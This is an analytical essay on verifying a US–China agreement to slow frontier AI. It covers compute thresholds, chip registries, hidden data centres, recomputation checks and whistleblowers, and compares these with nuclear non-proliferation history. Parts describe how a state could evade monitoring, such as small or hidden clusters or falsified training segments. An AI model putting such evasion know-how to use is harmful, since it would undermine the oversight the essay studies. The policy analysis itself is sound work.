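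Slowing American AI development may shrink the US lead over China less than expected, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slower American progress would slow China too, since China would have less to distill or steal. The effect would be stronger if companies limited how capable their models became than if they only delayed releasing them, because spies could still steal the weights of unreleased models.

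Carlsmith worries that many versions of an effective international agreement would concentrate power. A slowdown that leaves time for safety research has to let some advanced work continue, so someone must decide which projects may proceed. Whoever decides, or runs the only approved project, would control the most capable AI in the world. A body that could force its decisions on every country would resemble a world government, and Carlsmith doubts that creating one would be desirable even if it made AI much safer.

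Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging AI teams to merge, because fewer competitors usually means less pressure to cut corners. Their 2013 race model leaves out the danger of concentrated control, since a successful project counts as a success no matter how few people control it.

Racing concentrates power too, and gives others less chance to object. In Carlsmith's example, the winner of the race leads the world order, and that winner might be a company or a small group of officials. The fear of concentrated power is therefore a reason to choose the form of a restriction carefully, but a much weaker reason to have no restriction. A common limit on several national projects would leave more centres of power than a single joint project would, but inspectors would have to monitor all of them.

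## Checking that others comply

A government that agreed to slow AI development would want to check for itself that its rival was keeping a promise to do the same, and the rival might refuse to allow this.

### Why states refuse inspection

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that such refusals are often rational because an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal secrets that would help the inspecting state in a war or an arms race. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

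In their model, one state can try to arm in secret while another monitors it. An attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other state detects it with probability τ. An agreement saves the two states a total of *S* by avoiding an arms race, and some of that saving can reward the first state for not arming. *G* is how much better off that state would be with the new weapon than if the other caught and punished it. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, an agreement can deter cheating if:

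[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

The left side is the largest possible reward multiplied by the chance of losing it. The cheating state loses it if the attempt succeeds, because the weapon then becomes visible, or if the attempt fails and the other state detects it. The right side is the expected profit from cheating. If *S* is 1, *G* is 5 and *k* is 0.1, an attempt with a 10 per cent chance of success requires a chance of detection of at least 33 per cent. An attempt with a 20 per cent chance of success requires at least 88 per cent. Monitoring therefore has to be much better when a secret project can succeed quickly, which is discouraging for efforts to control AI.

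A state can also safely accept only so much monitoring. If inspectors learn too much, their government may gain more by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement. A deal that relies on inspection is possible only if the minimum openness needed to deter cheating is no more than the inspected state can safely accept. If inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

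Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three periods. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could monitor, but not armies or air forces, which would have required inspections. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help.

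Other scholars put more of the blame on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks are hard to satisfy mainly because the trade-off rules out monitoring good enough to reassure them. This explanation fits AI less well because Trump and Johnson rejected limits before anyone had seriously negotiated over inspections.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) identifies two features of a technology that affect the trade-off. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. When the two look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. Integration is how far the technology is built into a country's armed forces and wider economy. When it is highly integrated, inspectors are more likely to see unrelated secrets. Agreement is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and it is also highly integrated.

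AI comes close to this worst case. Training a customer-service assistant takes the same kinds of chips and code as training a hacking tool, and one model can often do both jobs. A limit on training compute partly avoids the problem, because inspectors need to know only how large a training run is, not what the model is for. The hardware is also fairly distinctive. According to the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, inspectors could recognise today's AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.

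AI is also highly integrated. The National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos for hacking in 2026, while ordinary businesses used closely related models. An inspector in a data centre might see military work, customers' records and trade secrets in the same building. An inspector could also steal the whole product by copying a terabyte of weights, whereas one who measures a missile can't take it away. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be riskier for a closed state, because less about it is already public, so China may be even more reluctant than the United States to allow inspections.

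### How many chips an inspector has to find

The number of chips needed for a training run is:

chips = training compute ÷ (useful operations per second per chip × seconds)

The H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, or roughly 40 per cent of its theoretical peak. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days, while a run of 10²⁴ would need about 290 for the same period.

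Newer chips lower these numbers. Nvidia's B200 has a peak speed about 2.3 times that of the H100. Developers can also use a less precise 8-bit number format, which roughly doubles the speed of either chip. The draft treaty assumes that developers use this format and reach half of the peak speed.

| Chip and method | 10²⁶ operations in 100 days | 10²⁴ operations in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit, 40% of peak | 29,000 chips | 290 chips |
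| H100, 8-bit, 50% of peak | 11,700 | 117 |
| B200, 16-bit, 40% of peak | 12,900 | 129 |
| B200, 8-bit, 50% of peak | 5,100 | 51 |

An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 29,000 of them use about 20 megawatts before cooling, as much as a small town. But 290 use only 0.2 megawatts, which would not stand out in a large office building. A developer evading the rules could also use a tenth as many chips and take ten times as long.

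Inspectors need to find the chips and check how they are used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into four questions: whether the runs a developer declared happened as described, whether those runs followed the rules, whether the declared data centres did anything else, and whether there are data centres that nobody declared. Anyone trying to cheat will exploit whichever check is weakest, so doing the other three very well doesn't help much.

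### Finding hidden data centres

A chip registry lists who owns each AI chip and where it is. Inspectors would check random samples of chips, from manufacture to destruction, and missing chips would point to a secret cluster. Chipmakers and distributors already have sales records, so a government could start a registry quickly. Chips already in circulation are harder to track. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft treaty, think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for three simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ operations each.

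Most plans for registries also leave out the chips in ordinary gaming computers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which assesses whether tracking and enforcement are technically feasible, leaves open whether such chips could be used to break an agreement.

Satellites can already spot large data centres by their size, their waste heat, and the substations and transmission lines that supply them. To evade detection, a state could build underground or underwater, spread its chips over many small sites, or hide them in a factory that already uses a lot of electricity, such as an aluminium smelter. Scher and colleagues would therefore send inspectors to every aluminium smelter. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement, but note that hiding from satellites can expose a project in other ways. For example, few companies know how to build an underwater data centre, and any of their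 staff could reveal the project.

Inspectors can confirm that a suspected data centre seen in satellite images is one, since servers and their cooling equipment are obvious from the inside. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. A visit on its own can show that a building contains chips, but not how they were used before the inspectors arrived. The paper also cites a scheme by Miles Brundage and colleagues with four levels of assurance. The highest adds short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception, and they do not think it is feasible yet.

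Scher and colleagues rated how useful each method would be to foreign inspectors. These are the authors' judgements, not results from trials.

| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Satellite images | Electricity monitoring | Inspections | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
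| 1,000 | 12 days | Somewhat useful | Not useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 117 days | Not useful | Not useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 16 | 2 years | Not useful | Not useful | Somewhat useful | Very useful |

Inspections get a high rating even for clusters of 100 chips, but inspectors first need to know which building to visit. For a small cluster, the only leads are sales records, the black market and informers.

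### Finding out what the chips are doing

Much of the work on verifying compliance starts from Yonadav Shavit's "What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?" (2023), named after a language model. Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are training, and that the developer keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors could then pick a random segment of the run, repeat the computation on chips they trust, and check whether they get roughly the same weights.

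Sampling keeps this cheap. If a developer has faked a fraction *f* of the segments and inspectors recompute *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one fake is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the segments are false, recomputing 300 of them at random gives a 95 per cent chance of catching one. In a run of 100,000 segments, that is only 0.3 per cent of the work. But this assumes that inspectors can always recognise a false segment. Repeated runs never match exactly, and Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might design code or data to pass the test without doing the computation. Researchers are still working on defences against this.

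Recomputation also cannot detect a run that the developer never declared. To find one, inspectors could attach sensors to the chips, measure their power use or temperature, and check whether the declared work accounts for the readings. Sensors could be added to existing chips, but they are imprecise. If a data centre has 100,000 H100s and the measurements are accurate to within 5 per cent, the work of as many as 5,000 chips could go unexplained, enough for 17 secret runs of 10²⁴ operations each over 100 days.

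A network tap copies a sample of the data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. This gives them more detail than a power meter does. But capturing all the data would require changing proprietary equipment, some of it packaged with the chips, and the developer would have to share its decryption keys. Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford also discuss this approach in "Verification for International AI Governance" (2025).

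*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a whole data centre and the outside world, so that inspectors would have one connection to watch instead of thousands. The method is not meant to establish whether the declared work is allowed, so inspectors would still need other checks for that.

Chips could also provide evidence of how they are used and where they are. With secure boot, a chip runs only approved system software, which could keep a signed log of the chip's work. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets inspectors run an agreed test on a model without seeing its weights, which reduces the trade-off between transparency and security. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. The time a chip takes to reply to servers at known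 locations could show roughly where it is, since no reply can travel faster than light.

The chips' owners have the most reason to break these features, and they keep the chips in their own buildings. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated a certified Intel security module. Intel reported that 55 weaknesses in security technologies made by it and its rival AMD came to light in 2024. Faults in the hardware itself usually can't be fixed after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. In 2024 Onni Aarne and colleagues at the think tank CNAS estimated that developing features that could resist a capable state would take two to five years. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress.

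Some designs would also make a chip slow down unless it regularly received a new licence. This would enforce the rules as well as check them, but it would let whoever issues the licences cripple another country's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to agree before anyone can do that.

### People who know

Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Inspectors could meet staff regularly and in private, offer rewards for reporting violations, and ask only about violations so that other secrets stay safe. These interviews may also expose a false story, because several people would have to tell it consistently. Intelligence agencies can recruit sources or intercept messages without the cooperation of the state being monitored.

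The sampling formula shows why large projects are vulnerable to exposure. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each member of a secret project that size had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent. With 20 carefully chosen people it would be 18 per cent, and a government that watched them closely could lower it further. Baker and colleagues accordingly call the effectiveness of all three methods unclear. Scher and colleagues are less cautious, rating whistleblowers "very useful" at every size.

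AI is also reducing the number of people who need to know about a violation. By May 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them, but acknowledge that somebody could remove this behaviour.

Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six layers of verification: security features on the chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. Any one layer could in principle be enough to answer all four questions, and each also protects the others. For example, a state would need engineers to tamper with its chips, and one of them might reveal it. In mid-2025 the three layers that rely on people were close to usable, while the three that rely on hardware still needed substantial research.

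Those layers are meant to catch projects that use thousands of chips for several months, such as a run of 10²⁶ operations on H100s. The draft treaty's ban begins at 10²⁴ operations, but a run of that size needs a few hundred chips at most and could go undetected.

### A draft treaty in detail

Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China and open to every other state. A technical body would do most of the work, under a council whose only members at first would be the United States and China.

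| Subject | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site |
| Further training of existing models | Banned above 10²³ operations |
| Clusters more powerful than 16 H100s | Only in declared and monitored facilities |
| Chip registers | First due within 120 days, then updated every 90 days |
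| Moving chips | 14 days' notice and prior approval |
| New chips | Monitored from the factory to the data centre |
| Suspicious sites | Access within 24 hours, at most 20 times a year in each country |
| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice; the state must give up or disable its large clusters |

The limit of 16 H100s would spare almost all hobbyists, since that many cost about $500,000 in 2025. A run of 10²⁴ operations would take two years on those chips. Newer hardware reaches the limit with far fewer chips, and a single standard server with eight B200s exceeds it. The 120-day deadline also looks unrealistic, because the paper's own appendix allows up to two years to find every cluster of 16 to 100 chips.

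Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models. Inspectors might work on site or use sealed cameras. They might also slow the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If the technical body could not establish what a cluster was doing, the owner would have to switch it off. Scher and colleagues expect the chance to run AI under supervision to attract states to the treaty, since the coalition would not sell chips to those that stayed out.

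A government accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then demand tighter monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment, and the others would promise not to treat this as aggression. That promise would be hard to rely on if the target were an American or Chinese data centre.

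The inspection procedure has a more basic flaw. A surprise inspection needs the whole council's agreement, so either the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having both countries gather intelligence independently. But for the two states that matter most, the treaty would then depend largely on spying, which they can do without a treaty.

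The timetable is also slow compared with the speed of a large data centre. On the draft's assumptions, 100,000 H100s would complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days. A state that openly broke the treaty could be almost halfway through such a run before its explanation was due. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips instead, which might delay such a breakout by a decade or more. They decided that good monitoring made destroying them unnecessary, and that it would also deprive the world of the benefits of existing AI.

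Proponents of a system that centralises computers and tracks researchers concede that governments could abuse it. They reply that building superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. That comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is near, but if it is decades away, the world would have accepted a lot of surveillance for little benefit.

The draft mainly controls training, because in August 2025 existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much just by running. That assumption may already be out of date, since in 2026 METR thought that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. If so, inspectors would also have to monitor how finished models were used, which Scher and colleagues expected to be harder and more intrusive. They warned that verification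 would become more difficult the longer governments waited.

### Why research on algorithms is hardest to check

If efficiency improves sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a capability that now takes 290 chips would take about eight after two years. A single invention can also bring a large gain. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. They therefore want to ban research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with research into better AI chips. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis could continue.

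Inspectors would have few physical signs to look for. A few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach to AI, and the result might be an idea that fits on a page. Satellites can't detect it, and nobody can confiscate it once several people understand it. Regulators would also struggle to define which ideas are forbidden, because a better way of training a medical model may work just as well for a general one.

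The trade-off between transparency and security is also worst here. Inspectors can measure the size of a training run without learning how it works, but to judge whether an algorithm is forbidden they have to understand it, which means learning the secret. Anthropic made redactions in METR's November report even though it had chosen to give METR access, which shows how sensitive this is.

The draft treaty relies mostly on monitoring people. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. A determined intelligence service might keep track of that many. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may know the basics. Most of them would probably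 obey a ban, which would slow the field considerably, but a government that secretly wanted the research done would need only a few people willing to break it.

Many ideas need large experiments before anyone knows whether they work, and inspectors could at least check those experiments. Under the draft treaty, any run above 10²² operations could use only techniques on an approved list, and an unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence of forbidden research. But nobody would inspect runs below that threshold, which 16 H100s can reach in about a week.

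## How nuclear non-proliferation works and where AI differs

Nuclear controls can't stop knowledge from spreading either. Six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, an outline of how it had built the bomb. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. The basic science has been public ever since, yet only nine states have nuclear weapons today, partly because governments have controlled the material needed to build them. Many people who want to restrict AI hope that controlling chips could work the same way.

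### Counting the material

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, usually uranium-235 or plutonium, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, so a state has to enrich the uranium, usually by spinning it as a gas in thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a reprocessing plant has to separate it from highly radioactive spent fuel. Both routes require large, specialised plants. The Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, cost nearly $2 billion, and more than 80 per cent of that went on producing fissile material.

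The IAEA tries to detect whether states divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. It measures diversion in "significant quantities". The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material from which the possibility of making a bomb "cannot be excluded", allowing for losses during manufacture. The glossary also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb, assuming it has already built the necessary plants and tested the bomb's other components.

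| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make the metal parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in pure compounds, such as oxide | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

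These times help determine how often inspectors visit, which is usually every one, three or twelve months, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). A state could in theory turn the most dangerous materials into bomb parts between two scheduled visits, but inspectors also come at random, sometimes with only 24 hours' notice.

Every plant keeps accounts, much as a bank does. Over a given period:

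material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result is rarely zero, because measurements are imperfect. Suppose that a reprocessing plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and that the error in its accounts has a standard deviation of 1 per cent, or 80 kg. If inspectors want a 95 per cent chance of noticing a loss and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the loss has to be about 3.3 standard deviations, which is roughly 260 kg, or 33 significant quantities. Inspectors at such plants therefore also rely on cameras, seals and more frequent checks. Most reactors are much easier to monitor because their fuel comes in rods that an inspector can count.

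Inspectors also have to choose what to measure. Suppose a store holds 1,000 containers with 1 kg of plutonium in each. A state that wanted 8 kg could empty eight of them, and inspectors who checked 250 at random would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one empty container. If the state instead took 8 grams from every container, only a precise measurement would reveal the loss. Inspectors therefore check many containers quickly and measure a few carefully. Baker reports that the IAEA aims for a detection probability of 90 to 95 per cent for the most sensitive material.

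The IAEA's official quantities are partly a compromise over money. Moore (2025) notes in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, and calculates that adopting the lower figure would require inspections about twice as often. This makes any change politically difficult for a chronically underfunded agency. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, roughly the price of 5,000 H100 chips.

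### Promises, suppliers and the Security Council

Safeguards are based on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which sets different obligations for two groups of states. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had tested nuclear weapons before 1967, may keep them. They promise not to help anyone else acquire them and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Any member can leave with three months' notice.

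India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA checks only particular facilities or materials in those three countries, and only selected facilities in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. During the original treaty negotiations, the United States and other nuclear-weapon states offered to accept safeguards on their commercial plants. Baker reports that this offer was critical in reassuring other countries that inspections would not disadvantage their industries.

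Countries that export nuclear technology also restrict its sale. In 1974 India tested a bomb that used plutonium from a reactor supplied by Canada. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on lists of goods that need a licence and on conditions for selling them. Its rules are not legally binding, and in 2008 it made an exception for India. Smugglers can also get round such controls, as the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan did when he sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

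If the IAEA can't establish that a state is keeping its promises, its board can refer the case to the UN Security Council. The board doesn't have to prove that the state is building a bomb, but Baker notes that in practice it seems to reserve referrals for fairly clear evidence of serious violations. The treaty sets no penalties, so the Council has to decide whether to impose sanctions or authorise force. Its five permanent members, each of which can veto such a decision, are the five states that the treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons.

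### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The first American plan was much more ambitious. In March 1946 a group led by the State Department's Dean Acheson and the public administrator David Lilienthal, with technical advice from the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspections alone could not control atomic energy. The group proposed that a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own the world's fissionable raw materials and run every dangerous plant. Countries could operate their own power reactors under licence. The authority would spread its plants among countries so that no state would have all the facilities if the system broke down.

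According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the proposal depended more on cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union than on immediate punishment. It also assumed that the authority could supply power plants with material "denatured" to make it unusable in weapons, but no such treatment exists.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. In June 1946, Baruch told its members that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). His version of the plan let private companies keep more of the mining and refining, promised swift punishment for violators, and removed the Security Council veto in atomic matters. It also required a survey of Soviet resources at the start, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end.

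Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace objected that the plan made the Soviet Union immediately reveal its only two bargaining assets, its scientific progress and its uranium reserves, after which Washington could decide whether to continue. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order, in which states would first destroy all atomic bombs, within three months of a treaty taking effect. Each country would punish its own violators, and the Council would keep its veto. In December ten of the twelve members voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was understood as a Soviet rejection.

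Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the failure had several causes, any of which might have been enough. The Soviet Union saw foreign inspectors as a threat to the survival of its government, while the United States could not trust an agreement without them. Coe and Vaynman's transparency–security trade-off describes the same obstacle. American generals wanted the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe. Stalin was determined to have his own, and forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. By mid-1946, both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

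American officials also expected their lead to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and high-grade uranium to build a bomb quickly. During the American monopoly, several generals and the usually pacifist philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured using or threatening force to stop a Soviet bomb. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, surprised most American planners. The Soviet and American arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

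Zaidi and Dafoe think that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan, though they caution that this is one case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side. The early negotiations are still a warning for AI, because a leading state that feels secure may see little reason to trade away its lead and may be wrong about how long it will last. They are also somewhat encouraging, since the United States adopted a proposal for international ownership of a whole industry within a year of Hiroshima.

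### How the treaty came about

The UN commission dissolved in 1952, and governments moved to more modest measures. In 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that used it peacefully. The IAEA opened four years later to promote nuclear energy as well as inspect it. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes*, a 2026 essay on the blog Signore Galilei, concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than giving one body a monopoly on a dangerous technology.

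Several events then made a treaty more urgent. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the superpowers close to nuclear war, and within a year they agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, and American officials worried that India, Japan and others would follow. The Soviet Union most feared a West German bomb, and it objected to an American plan for NATO allies to share a fleet of ships with nuclear missiles. After Washington gradually dropped the plan, the two governments were able to agree on the treaty's central promises. States began signing the treaty on 1 July 1968, and it took effect on 5 March 1970, nearly 25 years after Hiroshima.

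The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty because it limited other countries. They promised to negotiate over their own weapons, but the treaty set no deadline or numerical target. A restriction on frontier AI would have to begin with the leading powers, since most of the companies it would cover are American or Chinese. This is probably the least encouraging difference between the two cases. The closest nuclear equivalent is the series of agreements limiting American and Soviet missiles, which began only in 1972, when both sides already had thousands of warheads.

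### The record since 1970

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. More than sixty years later there are nine: the five recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory. Forecasts like Kennedy's tended to count states that could build a bomb, whether or not they wanted one, so judging the treaty against them may exaggerate how many states it stopped.

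Baker finds that no state has acquired nuclear weapons while a member of the treaty, and that none is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under full safeguards. But seven members pursued weapons in other ways: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. The most advanced programmes usually relied on undeclared plants.

Before 1991 Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme partly in buildings next to ones that inspectors regularly visited. Foreign governments learned how close Iraq had come to building a bomb only after it lost the Gulf War. The IAEA's agreements let inspectors check the material that states declared, but gave them little power to look for anything else. Negotiators had expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants, and many had considered broader inspections politically unacceptable.

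After this failure, the IAEA began using powers it already had, such as the power to collect dust and test it for uranium particles. In 1997 it also adopted the Additional Protocol, which requires a state to declare more of its nuclear industry, including factories that make centrifuges. Inspectors can then visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice. Each state has to accept the protocol separately, and many have not.

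As of 2023, Baker knew of no case in which a state had built or run a secret nuclear fuel plant while under the Additional Protocol. That is encouraging but weak evidence, since few states under the protocol have pursued a bomb. The IAEA also depends heavily on national intelligence agencies for tips on where to look. In 2021 it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states where the protocol was in force had undeclared material or activity.

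Inspectors detected North Korea's violations, but other governments failed to stop it from building a bomb. In 1992, the IAEA's first inspections found that the country had processed more plutonium than it admitted. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production from 1994, but broke down in 2002. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and it tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but an attack on North Korea would have risked a war that devastated Seoul.

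### Iran and the crisis of 2026

Non-proliferation controls have both succeeded and failed in Iran. Inspectors investigated a secret enrichment programme that became public in 2002, and in 2015 Iran accepted strict limits and extra inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018. Iran later expanded its enrichment and in 2021 stopped applying the Additional Protocol. By June 2025 it had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, containing roughly 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

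The IAEA board declared on 12 June 2025 that Iran was breaking its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States soon joined in. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants other than one at Isfahan, and inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites by November 2026, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared the Isfahan plant but not let anyone inspect it. The IAEA did not know exactly where it was or whether it held nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026).

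Another war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further attacks on nuclear facilities, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News). Iran then told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed under military threat (Associated Press, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

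Some proposals for restricting AI include sabotage or bombing as a last resort, but an attack can end the inspections that would reveal whether a damaged programme has resumed. Other governments may also become less willing to disclose a sensitive site if they think doing so will help somebody bomb it.

The treaty's members met in New York to review how it was working, but the meeting ended on 22 May 2026 without agreement, the third such failure in a row, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The conference president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". One major dispute was over a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence, while Iran rejected it and objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities.

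Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, takes a narrower view. Each of the three conferences deadlocked over one regional issue, and Goodman argues that future ones should not focus on such issues. In a November article for the UN's disarmament research institute, Khotcholava (2026) finds divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful use alike. A failed conference doesn't change anyone's legal obligations, and members still expressed general support for the treaty. But the nuclear powers' side of the exchange looks weaker than it did. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads until it expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

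### Why most states never built a bomb

Scholars disagree about how much of the restraint is due to the treaty. States that don't want nuclear weapons are more likely to join, so comparing members with non-members can overstate the treaty's effect. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in "Do Arms Control Treaties Work?" (2016) and still found that membership made states less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

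Alliances gave many states a reason to do without nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend Japan, West Germany and South Korea, and could threaten to weaken that promise if they built their own weapons. Gene Gerzhoy argues in "Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint" (2015) that this threat helped stop West Germany from doing so. American officials put similar pressure on South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s. In "Strategies of Inhibition" (2015), Francis Gavin treats the Non-Proliferation Treaty as one of many tools in a long American effort to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, along with sanctions and threats of force.

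Cost and domestic politics mattered too. In *Nuclear Logics* (2007), Etel Solingen argues that leaders who depend on foreign trade and investment have more to lose from a weapons programme than leaders who want economic self-sufficiency. Jacques Hymans argues in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that many programmes failed because of bad management, and that rulers who interfere with their scientists often get slow and unsuccessful projects.

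Some of these influences could carry over to AI. The United States might persuade allies not to train their own frontier models by guaranteeing them access to American ones. But neither the United States nor China has a protector that could offer it a similar guarantee. Investors also expect large profits from frontier AI, whereas a nuclear weapons programme costs a great deal and earns nothing.

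### Where chips resemble uranium and where they do not

Baker compares the problems of verifying nuclear and AI agreements, and Zaidi and Dafoe list several ways in which AI is unlike early nuclear technology. The table draws on both, with updated details for AI.

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | Easier to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck material | Fissile material; many countries have uranium, but few have enrichment plants | Advanced chips from a few factories; algorithms steadily reduce the number needed | AI now, perhaps not later |
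| Visibility | Explosions register on distant sensors; enrichment leaves distinctive particles | Large data centres are visible; small clusters and research often are not | Nuclear |
| Copying | Every bomb needs its own fissile material | One set of weights can run on any number of suitable computers | Nuclear |
| Civilian value | Mainly electricity, medicine and research | Uses throughout the economy, often of the same models that armies want | Nuclear |
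| Private ownership | States funded and controlled the early programmes | Private companies lead the research and own most of the systems | Nuclear |
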